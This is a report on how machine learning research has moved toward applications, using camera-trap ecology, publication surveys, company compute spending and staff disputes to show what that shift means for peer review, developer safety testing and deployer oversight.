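# The Shift of Machine Learning Research Toward Applications and Its Consequences for Safety Oversight

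## Methods research, applied research and the people who check them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This process is called training, and the resulting program is called a model. Researchers have long worked mainly on general methods, which they compare using benchmarks, or fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A growing part of their work now starts from a particular use, often inside a company that will sell the result. This changes who can notice possible harm, because the people who check research for risk each see it at a different stage between the first idea and everyday use.

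Both methods researchers and applied researchers have worked on recognising animals in photographs from camera traps, which are cameras that a passing animal sets off. In the benchmark version of the problem, researchers take a large collection of photographs already labelled by species, hold some back as a test, and train a model to name the animal in each. They score the model by accuracy, the share of test photographs it labels correctly. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 result in which Norouzzadeh and colleagues passed 93% on 48 species from the Serengeti, roughly the level of human volunteers and much faster. A rival method that scored 95% on the same test would count as progress.

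Ecologists who place cameras across a forest usually want to estimate where a species lives and which features of a site are associated with its presence, as Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026) describe in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*. Labelling every photograph is seldom the goal. The statistical models that produce these estimates typically assume that every label is correct. Even a low error rate can bias the results, though Haucke and colleagues also cite studies in which the estimates remained reliable despite labelling errors.

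So the ecologist needs to know how far to trust each label. Classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the photographs labelled "leopard" with a confidence of 0.8 should show a leopard. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports this error alongside accuracy for a classifier for African forests. Most classifiers need such a check because, as Cohen, Schliep and colleagues point out in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026), their raw scores are generally not probabilities. Many ecologists discard the low-confidence pictures, which can remove whole sites from a survey and bias the results. If a model gave its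 lowest confidence scores to pictures of thin deer, for example, discarding those pictures would make the herd look healthier than it is.

A model can therefore score well and still produce a poor survey. Chan, Brookes and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models*, trained a model to find video clips in which chimpanzees react to the camera. Ecologists remove those clips before they estimate a population, because a curious animal lingers in view and inflates the count. The model scored 87.82% on the standard measure, mean average precision, but it did worse on clips with a reaction (73.95%) than on clips without one (95.31%). When the model's selection replaced an expert's, the estimated number of chimpanzees rose by 14% or 21%, depending on the statistical formula. The expert-based estimates were already imprecise (one was 1,680 animals, with an interval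 from 578 to 3,235), but the model's errors raised the estimate under both formulas, and nobody could have predicted that from the score alone.

### Two kinds of research

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, gave the two approaches their current names. In methods-driven research, researchers seek generally useful algorithms and judge them on standard benchmarks. In application-driven research, they start from a specific real-world problem and judge success by its needs. Rolnick and colleagues contrast the two approaches on tasks, metrics, domain knowledge and method design.

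A methods researcher usually works on an existing task. Three popular benchmarks and testbeds, ImageNet, MS COCO and OpenAI Gym, were cited about 26,000 times in 2023. An applied researcher has to define the task with the people who have the problem, and turning a question like "where does this species live?" into something a model can learn is often a large part of the job. The task then determines the metric. Mapping land cover from satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, but the first has to run efficiently over huge areas and the second needs uncertainty estimates. The test set also has to change, because if researchers hold back photographs at random, the test pictures come from the same places as the training pictures, and the score can greatly overstate how well the model will do somewhere new.

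Methods researchers tend to use very large datasets and give less attention to where the data came from. Applied researchers often have few labelled examples, so they add information from specialists, such as the location of each picture or readings from sensors that record more than visible colour. They can also use domain knowledge to design the method. A model of a physical process can have the conservation of energy built in, whereas a methods researcher prefers an algorithm without such assumptions because it will carry over to other problems. That generality can reduce performance on a particular problem. Rolnick and colleagues note that on many satellite-image problems, a random forest (an older and simpler technique that combines many decision trees) beats the Vision Transformer, a celebrated design from benchmark research.

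Methods research and applied research differ by degree. Researchers first developed Fourier neural operators to solve the equations of fluid flow, and now use them to help predict the properties of materials. The iNaturalist dataset grew out of a biodiversity problem and became a standard test of learning from very uneven data. Rolnick and colleagues want applied work to have a place alongside methods work, but they accept that some narrow applied papers belong in the journals of other sciences.

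They complain that machine learning as a profession undervalues applied research. Reviewers ask for results on familiar benchmarks even when those have little to do with the problem. They dismiss even large fields such as agriculture and healthcare as niche, and they treat a method's simplicity as a flaw. In hiring, applied researchers look less productive because they may spend a long time building a dataset and getting a community's permission before they can publish. Courses present algorithms in isolation, as a series in which each is more accurate than the last, and student competitions provide data that somebody else has already cleaned.

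Rolnick and colleagues do applied work themselves, and they argue from experience rather than from a count of rejected papers or failed job applications. In an older paper, *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) reviewed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main machine learning venues. Of the 148 with experiments, only one interpreted its results in terms of the field that the data came from. Wagstaff argued that a percentage means nothing by itself, since 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises but far too low for deciding which mushrooms to eat. The review covered one conference in one year, long before today's products, so it is better evidence of where the complaint came from than of how well it applies now.

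### From an idea to everyday use

A result in machine learning can pass through six stages: an idea, a paper, a trained model, internal use, a product, and use by a deployer. Few results go through all of them. A company may train and sell a model without writing a paper, and most papers never lead to a product.

The main formal check on a research idea is the institutional review board, a committee that must approve certain research on human subjects before it starts. A trial of a diagnostic model on patients involves human subjects, unlike a study that only sorts photographs of wildlife.

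Once a paper is written, other researchers, called peer reviewers, judge its originality, quality, clarity and significance for a journal or conference. Some venues add an ethics review, in which designated reviewers look for possible harms from the paper or project. Both groups see a description of the research, not what people will eventually use.

The developer is the organisation that trained the model and holds it. A narrow model does one job, such as naming species. A general-purpose model learns from broad data, and others can adapt it to many different tasks. The developer's safety team carries out in-house evaluation, which means safety tests of the company's own models, often including attempts to provoke harmful output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they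 plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. Most of this risk management remains voluntary, though a few legal regimes have begun to require parts of it. An outside evaluator, separate from both the developer and the later deployer, may also test the model. In the closest form of this work, embedded assessment, evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee.

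Internal use means that a developer uses its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. Most outsiders can see less of this stage than of any other. Bengio and colleagues list models in internal use among the things that the public and policymakers know least about. Only the company's own safety team and any outside evaluators it has let in can check this use.

An AI product includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Deployment means making such a system available for real use. This is when regulators become involved. They are public authorities that enforce the law on products and decide whether some products may be sold at all. Some legislators want to give part of this work to independent verification organisations, which are licensed or officially designated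 to check whether AI systems meet set safety criteria.

The last is the deployer, an organisation such as a hospital or bank that uses a model built by others. It can run a field study, which tests the system with its real users in the setting where it will work. Once people are using the system, the deployer can do post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting evidence about the system's behaviour and effects. Developers and governments can monitor too, but the deployer is closest to the system in use.

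Camera-trap research shows how much a deployer may still have to find out about a model. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a general biological image model with leading benchmark scores, on images from 546 cameras. Accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at 162. Predicting which group a new site will fall into is still an open problem. Retraining the model on a site's own images, the obvious remedy, can reduce accuracy. When the researchers retrained it on past images from each of 20 cameras and tested it on the following period, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful method raised average accuracy to 82.2%. A developer's test of the original model could not have covered either version, because neither existed until someone adapted the model to the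 site.

### The hazard of a model and the risk of a use

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A model's hazard is therefore something it can do or get wrong, while the risk depends on who uses the model, for what, and with what safeguards.

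In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay published on AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety have no answer until someone names a context. Their example is a language model that can use public information about a person to write them a persuasive email. This ability is a hazard because a fraudster could use it for phishing, which lures people to a malicious page or attachment. But the email may be word for word what an honest marketer would send, and the model never receives the malicious page behind the link. The risk depends on who sends the emails, how many they send, and whether the recipient's mail filter catches them. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

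Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim that AI safety is not a model property. They say it is mostly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias, and that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Later events favour that reply on at least one point. Narayanan and Kapoor had played down the danger of models helping to make biological weapons, arguing that the information was easy to find and the laboratory work was the hard part. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before they knew of any particular use, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make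 such weapons.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" safety, which is work on the general model, from "downstream" safety, which is the assessment of a system in its context. Engineers have practiced downstream safety for longer, starting with the rockets and weapons of the 1950s. The two kinds of work need different people. A developer can look for a model's hazards before release without a particular user in mind, but estimating the risk of a use takes someone who knows the setting, such as a hospital ward, a bank or a forest, and the work has to be repeated for each new setting.

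Peer reviewers and ethics reviewers check work near the start of the path from research to deployment, and deployers check it at the end. If more of the research happens late, in a company's internal work or when someone adapts a general model to one product, some of it will never go through the early checks, and the later checks will have to catch the problems the early ones would have caught. The rest of this report is about what happens to each check in that case, and whether anyone catches what it misses.

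## How much machine learning research has moved toward applications

The claim that machine learning research is moving toward applications may mean that machine learning conferences accept more application-driven papers, that scientists in other fields use more machine learning, or that companies do more of the work that universities used to do. Each of these can happen without the others, and each changes who sees research before it reaches users. For example, a medical journal may publish a cardiologist's diagnostic model without having a machine learning researcher review it, and a company that publishes nothing about its model goes through no peer review.

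There is good evidence that other sciences are using more machine learning and that companies build nearly all of the most prominent models, but much less evidence on whether conferences are publishing a larger share of applied work.

### Inside machine learning conferences

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, received 21,575 papers for its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). For 2026, the organisers asked everyone submitting to that track to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results (NeurIPS, 2026). A Use-Inspired paper's main contribution is to frame a problem or design an approach around the needs of a specific real-world application, often with help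 from people who work in that area. This is very close to what Rolnick and colleagues call application-driven research.

The organisers gave two examples. Pauls and colleagues (2024) estimate the height of forest canopies. They use existing core models, but identify what is unusual about the data and design a loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise) to suit it. Rühling Cachay and colleagues (2024) imitate a global climate model over long periods and compare their results with those of machine learning and physics models. The organisers put Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in pictures, under General because its creators did not use the needs of any particular application to motivate or test it.

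NeurIPS gives reviewers the same form for every type of paper but tells them to interpret the criteria differently for each. For a Use-Inspired paper, they check that people outside the conference already had the need, and that it wasn't invented to justify an interesting method. They should expect datasets other than the usual benchmarks. Researchers who propose a new method should compare it with whatever practitioners use now, even if that involves no machine learning. A new combination of old methods can count as original, and ease of use counts in a paper's favour. These rules address several of Rolnick and colleagues' complaints about reviewers, though a paper must still teach methods researchers something. The Use-Inspired guidance does not direct reviewers to consider harm to the eventual users, which NeurIPS leaves to its separate ethics review.

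The new type shows that the organisers recognise applied work, but not that researchers are doing more of it. Both example papers date from 2024, two years before the label existed, and the number of papers with the label would have risen from zero in 2026 even if research had not changed. NeurIPS expected most submissions to be General and does not appear to have published a count for each type. A count would also be hard to interpret, because authors pick their own type and some applied work goes elsewhere. The organisers give the example of *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, a critical study of medical AI that they would send to a different track because its main subject is evaluation.

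NeurIPS founded its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 and reports that submissions reached 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. For 2026 the organisers renamed it Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) defined evaluation broadly enough to include user studies, audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The organisers welcome evaluations inspired by a particular use and do not require a paper to beat an earlier result. This gives researchers who test systems in context a clearer place to publish. It also makes the track's submission figures an unreliable measure of growth, since the organisers expect it to draw papers that would previously have gone to the main track.

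Applied research may have a place to publish but still lack competent reviewers. After the 2025 round, the organisers wrote that submissions increasingly came from specialised areas such as medicine, which their reviewers did not cover well enough. Of the 155 reviewers who answered a survey, 11% said they had judged datasets from the paper alone.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a subject area called application-driven machine learning, for work that starts from the needs of end users in areas such as healthcare and climate and also interests machine learning researchers. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has separate entries for health and biotechnology, the physical sciences, sustainability and the social sciences. Counts by area are scarcer. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the 2024 International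 Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 312 papers on applications to physics, chemistry, biology and similar sciences, compared with 1,037 on representation learning for images, sound and language, but these figures cover only one year and so cannot show a trend.

Several researchers have tracked paper topics over longer periods, but these topics mostly describe techniques. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. Seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision, and there were 2.39 times as many papers on large language models. The five steepest declines were all in core machine learning, including graph learning and fairness theory. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) traces how language models overtook reinforcement learning, in which a program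 learns from rewards, at NeurIPS by 2025. A paper on language models would count the same whether it was about hospital records or the mathematics of training.

*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) provides only weak evidence against a shift toward applications. Among 150 topics, the group with rising popularity consists of basic machine learning tasks such as classification, but that group could easily include applied work, such as a paper on classifying tumours.

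In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of theoretical papers fell from 10% in 2014 to 6% in 2024, although their number rose from roughly 120 to roughly 720 because the conferences grew tenfold. The falling share does not by itself show a shift toward applications, because the study counts all other papers as empirical, including those that introduce a new general algorithm and test it only on ImageNet.

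*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) credits Yuan and colleagues (2020) with documenting a move from theory to application. The 2026 study of 106,622 conference papers does not test that claim, since its twelve indicators cover impact, collaboration and authorship.

### Into other sciences

Applications of machine learning have clearly grown outside computer science, although the size of the growth depends heavily on how one counts. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They wanted to find scientists who use AI methods, so they excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers mostly develop them.

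To avoid relying on a list of keywords, the researchers adapted BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text. They trained it on papers from AI journals and conferences as positive examples and a random sample of other papers as negative ones. The model then classified each paper by its title and abstract, and flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, as using AI. Experts labelled 1,320 papers, and the model had an F1 score of 0.875 against their labels, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged papers that use AI) with recall (the share of AI papers that the model flags).

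That is a good score, but even a low error rate can distort the count when few papers use AI. If the model wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the papers without AI, it would add about 200,000 false hits, or two-thirds of the total that Hao and colleagues found, and 1,320 papers is a small sample for ruling that out. The model also misses any use of AI that the title and abstract leave out.

The trend in AI use is more reliable than the total. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of papers using AI grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology, with the other four disciplines in between. The 0.75% figure is an average over all those years, so the current rate must be higher.

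Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, give a figure for 2024 alone and distinguish using AI from mentioning it. A keyword search would count both a sociologist's essay on the ethics of chatbots, which only mentions AI, and a study in which a sociologist used a model to sort thousands of interview answers. Castro-Torres and colleagues had a language model read the abstracts of 227 million works, copy out the sentences about methods, and decide whether each method was AI. They then divided the number of works that used AI by the number that reported any method, because a purely conceptual essay could not have used AI as a method.

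On this basis, AI use in 2024 was 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences, and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Within these groups, the rate was 23.5% in computer science and 10% in neuroscience, but below 1% in ecology, where the camera-trap researchers work. Castro-Torres and colleagues got consistently higher figures in the physical and social sciences when they instead counted every work with one of 60 AI terms.

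Estimates depend even more on which part of a paper is searched. Castro-Torres and colleagues searched 347,522 articles from PLOS ONE, a journal that covers many sciences, and found AI in 2.1% of them using the abstracts and 7.6% using the methods sections. They suspect that 7.6% is too high for science as a whole, because PLOS ONE favours quantitative work and they did not check the full-text results for false positives. Still, both figures describe the same articles, so studies based on abstracts probably miss a good deal of AI use. Reviewers may also overlook methods that seem too routine to mention in an abstract.

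Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning terms and found 4.9 million papers. They ignored "neural network" in neuroscience, where it can mean a network in the brain, and "GPT" in pharmacology, where it stands for a marker of liver toxicity. The papers they found made up 15% of papers in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine.

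About 740,000 of those papers are in medicine, more than twice as many as Hao and colleagues found in medicine and five other sciences combined. The most likely reason is that Méndez Isla and colleagues count linear and logistic regression as machine learning, although medical researchers used these statistical techniques long before machine learning became popular. Castro-Torres and colleagues classify logistic regression as non-AI, so a hospital study that uses it to predict which patients will return counts as machine learning in one survey and as ordinary statistics in another.

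| Study | What counts | Divided by | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Title and abstract that a trained model classes as AI | All papers in six natural sciences | 1980–2025 | 0.75% |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues, abstracts | An AI method in the abstract | Works that report any method | 2024 | 2.8% to 10.7%, by group of sciences |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues, full texts | An AI method in the methods section | PLOS ONE articles | 2003–2024 | 7.6% |
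| Méndez Isla and colleagues | One of 255 terms, including regression | All papers in the field | 1990–2025 | 3% in medicine, 15% in computer science |

All of these studies found a shift toward applications. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2024, AI use grew 20-fold in medicine and at least quadrupled in every other field except control and systems engineering, an early adopter, where it nearly tripled.

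Ding and colleagues (2026), cited by Méndez Isla and colleagues, sorted papers by whether they advance AI, adapt an existing model, use one as a tool or discuss the subject. Tool use was the most common category in every domain. Méndez Isla and colleagues also report that scientists have relied more since 2022 on commercial models whose data and inner workings they cannot inspect. Researchers who use such a model may therefore be unable to tell a medical journal's reviewer how it reached its answers.

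Growth has also been uneven within each science. Hao and colleagues mapped every paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how much of that space a batch of papers covers. Papers using AI covered 4.63% less than other papers. The gap is modest, but it appeared in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. The main reason seems to be that scientists apply AI where there is already plenty of data to train on. They also have a personal incentive to use AI. Those who do publish about three times as many papers as those who do not and receive nearly five times as many citations, although Hao and colleagues cannot show that AI is the cause.

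Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers using AI were more likely to be retracted than other papers, except in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering fields. The higher retraction rate could mean that the research was worse or that it was scrutinized more closely after publication. Either way, peer reviewers had approved papers that journals later retracted.

### Into companies

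*Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%, with OpenAI alone making 19. Companies and universities made five more together, and universities made one on their own.

The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models because they advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. It doesn't include a classifier that an ecologist trains for one forest, or most of the models shared on the website Hugging Face, where uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. The 91.6% figure is therefore companies' share of the most prominent models, and their share of all machine learning work could be far lower.

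Developers also disclose less about these models than they used to. They released 80 of the 95 without the training code, and only four with fully open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), dataset size or training length for several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI points out that outside researchers find it harder to reproduce results and check safety claims without the training code.

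Companies have become less visible at conferences. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since dropped noticeably. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) tracked funding through the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Stanford HAI counted 19 publications from companies among the hundred most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six among those of 2024, though the recent lists may change as citations build up.

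These declines need to be interpreted with care. Coakley and colleagues count a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer as a company paper. Acknowledgements give only a minimum estimate of funding, because some authors do not name their funders. The number of company papers can also rise while their share falls. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so company papers could lose almost half their share before their number fell. The pattern also varies by subject. Li and colleagues found that collaboration with industry shrank in machine learning proper but remained strong in research on web search and information retrieval.

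Companies can dominate model development while their share of published papers falls, because they can release a model without writing a paper about it. A company that publishes less will have a smaller share of the literature, even if its models have as many users as before. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. Gnewuch and colleagues did not test the idea, but they think the decline could mean that large technology companies increasingly publish through their own channels, without peer review.

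The papers companies still send to conferences may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of their work. Since 2018, company papers have tended to document their experiments at least as well as academic ones, and Coakley and colleagues suspect this is because the remaining company papers are essentially academic research. While the most prominent models were becoming harder to check, conference research was opening up considerably. Across all authors, the share of empirical papers that offer their code and use open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

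Machine learning research that moves into companies does not necessarily become more applied. The developers of a general-purpose model compare it with rivals on benchmarks, much as methods researchers would. But their model goes into a product, often without the published account that a university group would have written.

### What nobody has counted

These figures support the claims that scientists in nearly every field use more machine learning than they did twenty years ago, and that a few companies build most of the prominent models while disclosing less about them. They do not show what share of machine learning research is application-driven or whether that share is rising.

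Researchers could measure how far the field has moved toward applications by applying one definition, such as the one NeurIPS uses for Use-Inspired papers, to a random sample of conference papers from each of the past ten years. Reading the papers by hand would be slow, and automation may not be reliable enough. Coakley and colleagues' language model was good at detecting whether a paper gives its code or names its hardware. It was least accurate at detecting whether a paper clearly states its problem, goal and contribution, so they dropped those items from their analysis. Separating application-driven from methods-driven research would require that information.

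These surveys miss some applied work because no paper describes it. A hospital that adjusts a commercial model to its own patients has no reason to write a paper, and a company has reasons not to describe how it uses unreleased models internally. The surveys also do not record what happened to the models in the papers they count, so a medical study counts the same whether its model stayed on a researcher's computer or was used on a ward.

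## Why research has moved toward applications

Applied research has grown even though many reviewers undervalue it. General-purpose models have made applications easier to build, and frontier models (the most capable of their time) have become too expensive for universities to train. Companies need products that earn money, and researchers can learn things from a system in use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. These causes overlap, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of the shift each one explains.

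### Models that already do most of the job

Suppose a hospital wants to find every radiology report that mentions an unexpected lump in a lung, so it can book follow-up scans. Ten years ago this would have been a research project. Radiologists would have labelled thousands of old reports by hand, and a specialist would have designed a model for that one job and trained it on those reports. Most of the effort, and most of what was worth publishing, would have been in building the model.

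Today the hospital can start from a general-purpose model that can already read English and has learned a good deal of medicine. An employee describes the task in a paragraph, adds a few examples and may have a first version the same day. If it makes too many mistakes, the hospital can fine-tune it (train it a little further) on its own reports. It is still uncertain whether the model will work at that hospital, where radiologists may use their own abbreviations, copy sentences from earlier reports, or write "nodule unchanged since 2019", which may call for no new scan.

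Answering that question takes a lot of work. Say the hospital produces 50,000 reports a year and 2% of them, or 1,000, mention such a lump. A model that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would miss 50 patients a year and raise 2,450 false alarms, so only 28% of the flagged reports would need a follow-up. To measure the 95% figure to within about three percentage points, the hospital needs about 200 reports that mention a lump, and finding them would take reading about 10,000 random reports. It could read only the reports that contain words like "nodule", but that wouldn't show how the model handles reports that describe a lump in other words. So the radiologists may still have to label thousands of reports, now to test a model rather than to train one.

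Evaluation therefore makes up, or at least should make up, a larger part of the research than it used to. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies. Nearly half relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data. General-purpose models make it easy to study medical applications without using patient records.

General-purpose models may have sped up the shift, but they did not start it. Machine learning was spreading through medicine and other sciences well before 2022, when chatbots made these models widely available. The models also do not work equally well everywhere, as the camera-trap results showed.

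### The cost of frontier models

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost grows more than a thousandfold in eight years. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

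Leading developers spend far more than that in total. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. This spending also covers running models for customers, so it overstates the cost of research.

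Companies have more than a thousand times as much compute as universities, and no university could build a frontier system on a par with industry's, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI. University clusters grow by about 18% a year and industrial ones by about 78%, according to the *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025). At those rates, the gap would widen nearly eightfold in five years.

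Academics who cannot train a frontier model can still adapt, test or apply one. They could also turn to theory or small models, so cost alone does not explain why they would choose applications, and funders' priorities are part of the reason. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to compute, prioritised "societal challenges" in areas such as agriculture and health care, Inside Higher Ed reported. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit known for its open language models, now depends mainly on a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI to costly frontier research. The Decoder links this change to the departure of several of the institute's model researchers, whom Microsoft hired.

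*Resource Democratization* (2024) surveyed more than 500 researchers and found that they worried more about talent and data than about access to compute, with few differences between universities and companies. Some may have given up on projects that needed a lot of compute long before the survey, and so no longer worried about access to it. Spending has also grown several times over since the survey.

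The cost of one strong model may also be lower than headline figures suggest. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run in its key findings, used about 5 × 10^26. But even 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 H100s for roughly nine months at 40% of their peak speed, and a university would first have to pay for all the experiments needed to learn how to train such a model.

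If cost were driving researchers out of universities, more new graduates should be leaving for industry. Until recently they were. Stanford HAI's figures for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada now show a different pattern:

| Year | To industry | To academia | To government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

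The number of graduates going to industry hardly changed, while the number going to academia nearly doubled. (Stanford HAI's list of highlights wrongly gives industry's share as flat.) The graduates who went to academia joined institutions that cannot train frontier models. This would fit a shift toward adapting and applying such models, but the survey does not record what the graduates work on, and it leaves out senior researchers who change jobs.

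Companies also influence academic research through collaboration. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared about 9,250 papers with published code from four areas of AI. Purely academic teams wrote 79.5% of them and covered a wider range of topics than purely industrial teams. Mixed teams, which wrote 15.5%, chose topics similar to those of the industrial teams. A professor who needs a company's chips or data may have to study questions that interest the company, although professors who already share those interests are also the most likely to collaborate.

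### Competition and revenue

The same costs push companies toward applications. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI notes that the largest developers are planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. They have to convince investors that their products will bring in revenue. This pressure also affects which experiments individual researchers choose to run. An Anthropic researcher interviewed for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* contrasted a PhD student, who pursues a question because it is interesting, with a researcher at a frontier company, who has to ask whether the answer would be "ultimately less useful to making Claude smarter".

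In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The article, which The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, drew on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, and several people said that in recent months those who did not work on language models had often received none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, chief executive Sam Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

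Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Chen gave no breakdown, most of the employees were anonymous, and some had left the company. Both sides may be right, because a company can describe work on better language models as foundational research while an employee who studies something else sees it as product development.

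The departure of Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, shows how hard it is to separate commercial pressure from scientific judgment. Tworek wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting the old. People close to Tworek said the leadership refused requests for more compute and staff. But according to people familiar with the dispute, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design was more promising. That is a disagreement about which research will work, although a company under less pressure might have funded both.

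Google reorganised its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in August 2026. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The same day, news broke that Jeff Dean, the longtime chief scientist, was leaving. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google’s DeepMind* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who believed the laboratory was losing its independence. Google replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy. One engineer complained that Google had spent the previous summer protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT while its rivals improved at coding. The engineer objected to Google's choice of product, which suggests how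 far commercial thinking had already spread among the technical staff.

John Langford and colleagues set up AI Frontiers inside Microsoft Research in 2023 because they thought a lone researcher with a clever idea could no longer keep up with larger teams. The group grew to about 50 people and worked on AI agents and on new ways to design and train models. In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, the company's much larger model and product division. In November, Langford (2026) announced in *The End of AI Frontiers* that the group was over and that its founding leaders were leaving.

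Langford describes the new division's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Langford thinks this is mistaken but understands the business reason for it, which is that a company can predict the gain from a bigger model far better than the gain from a research project. Langford decided against returning to Microsoft Research partly because research there would have had "no path to real use", so the dispute was not between pure science and products. By Langford's account, Microsoft AI preferred to collect data and build bigger versions of a known design, which is neither methods research nor application-driven research as Rolnick and colleagues define it.

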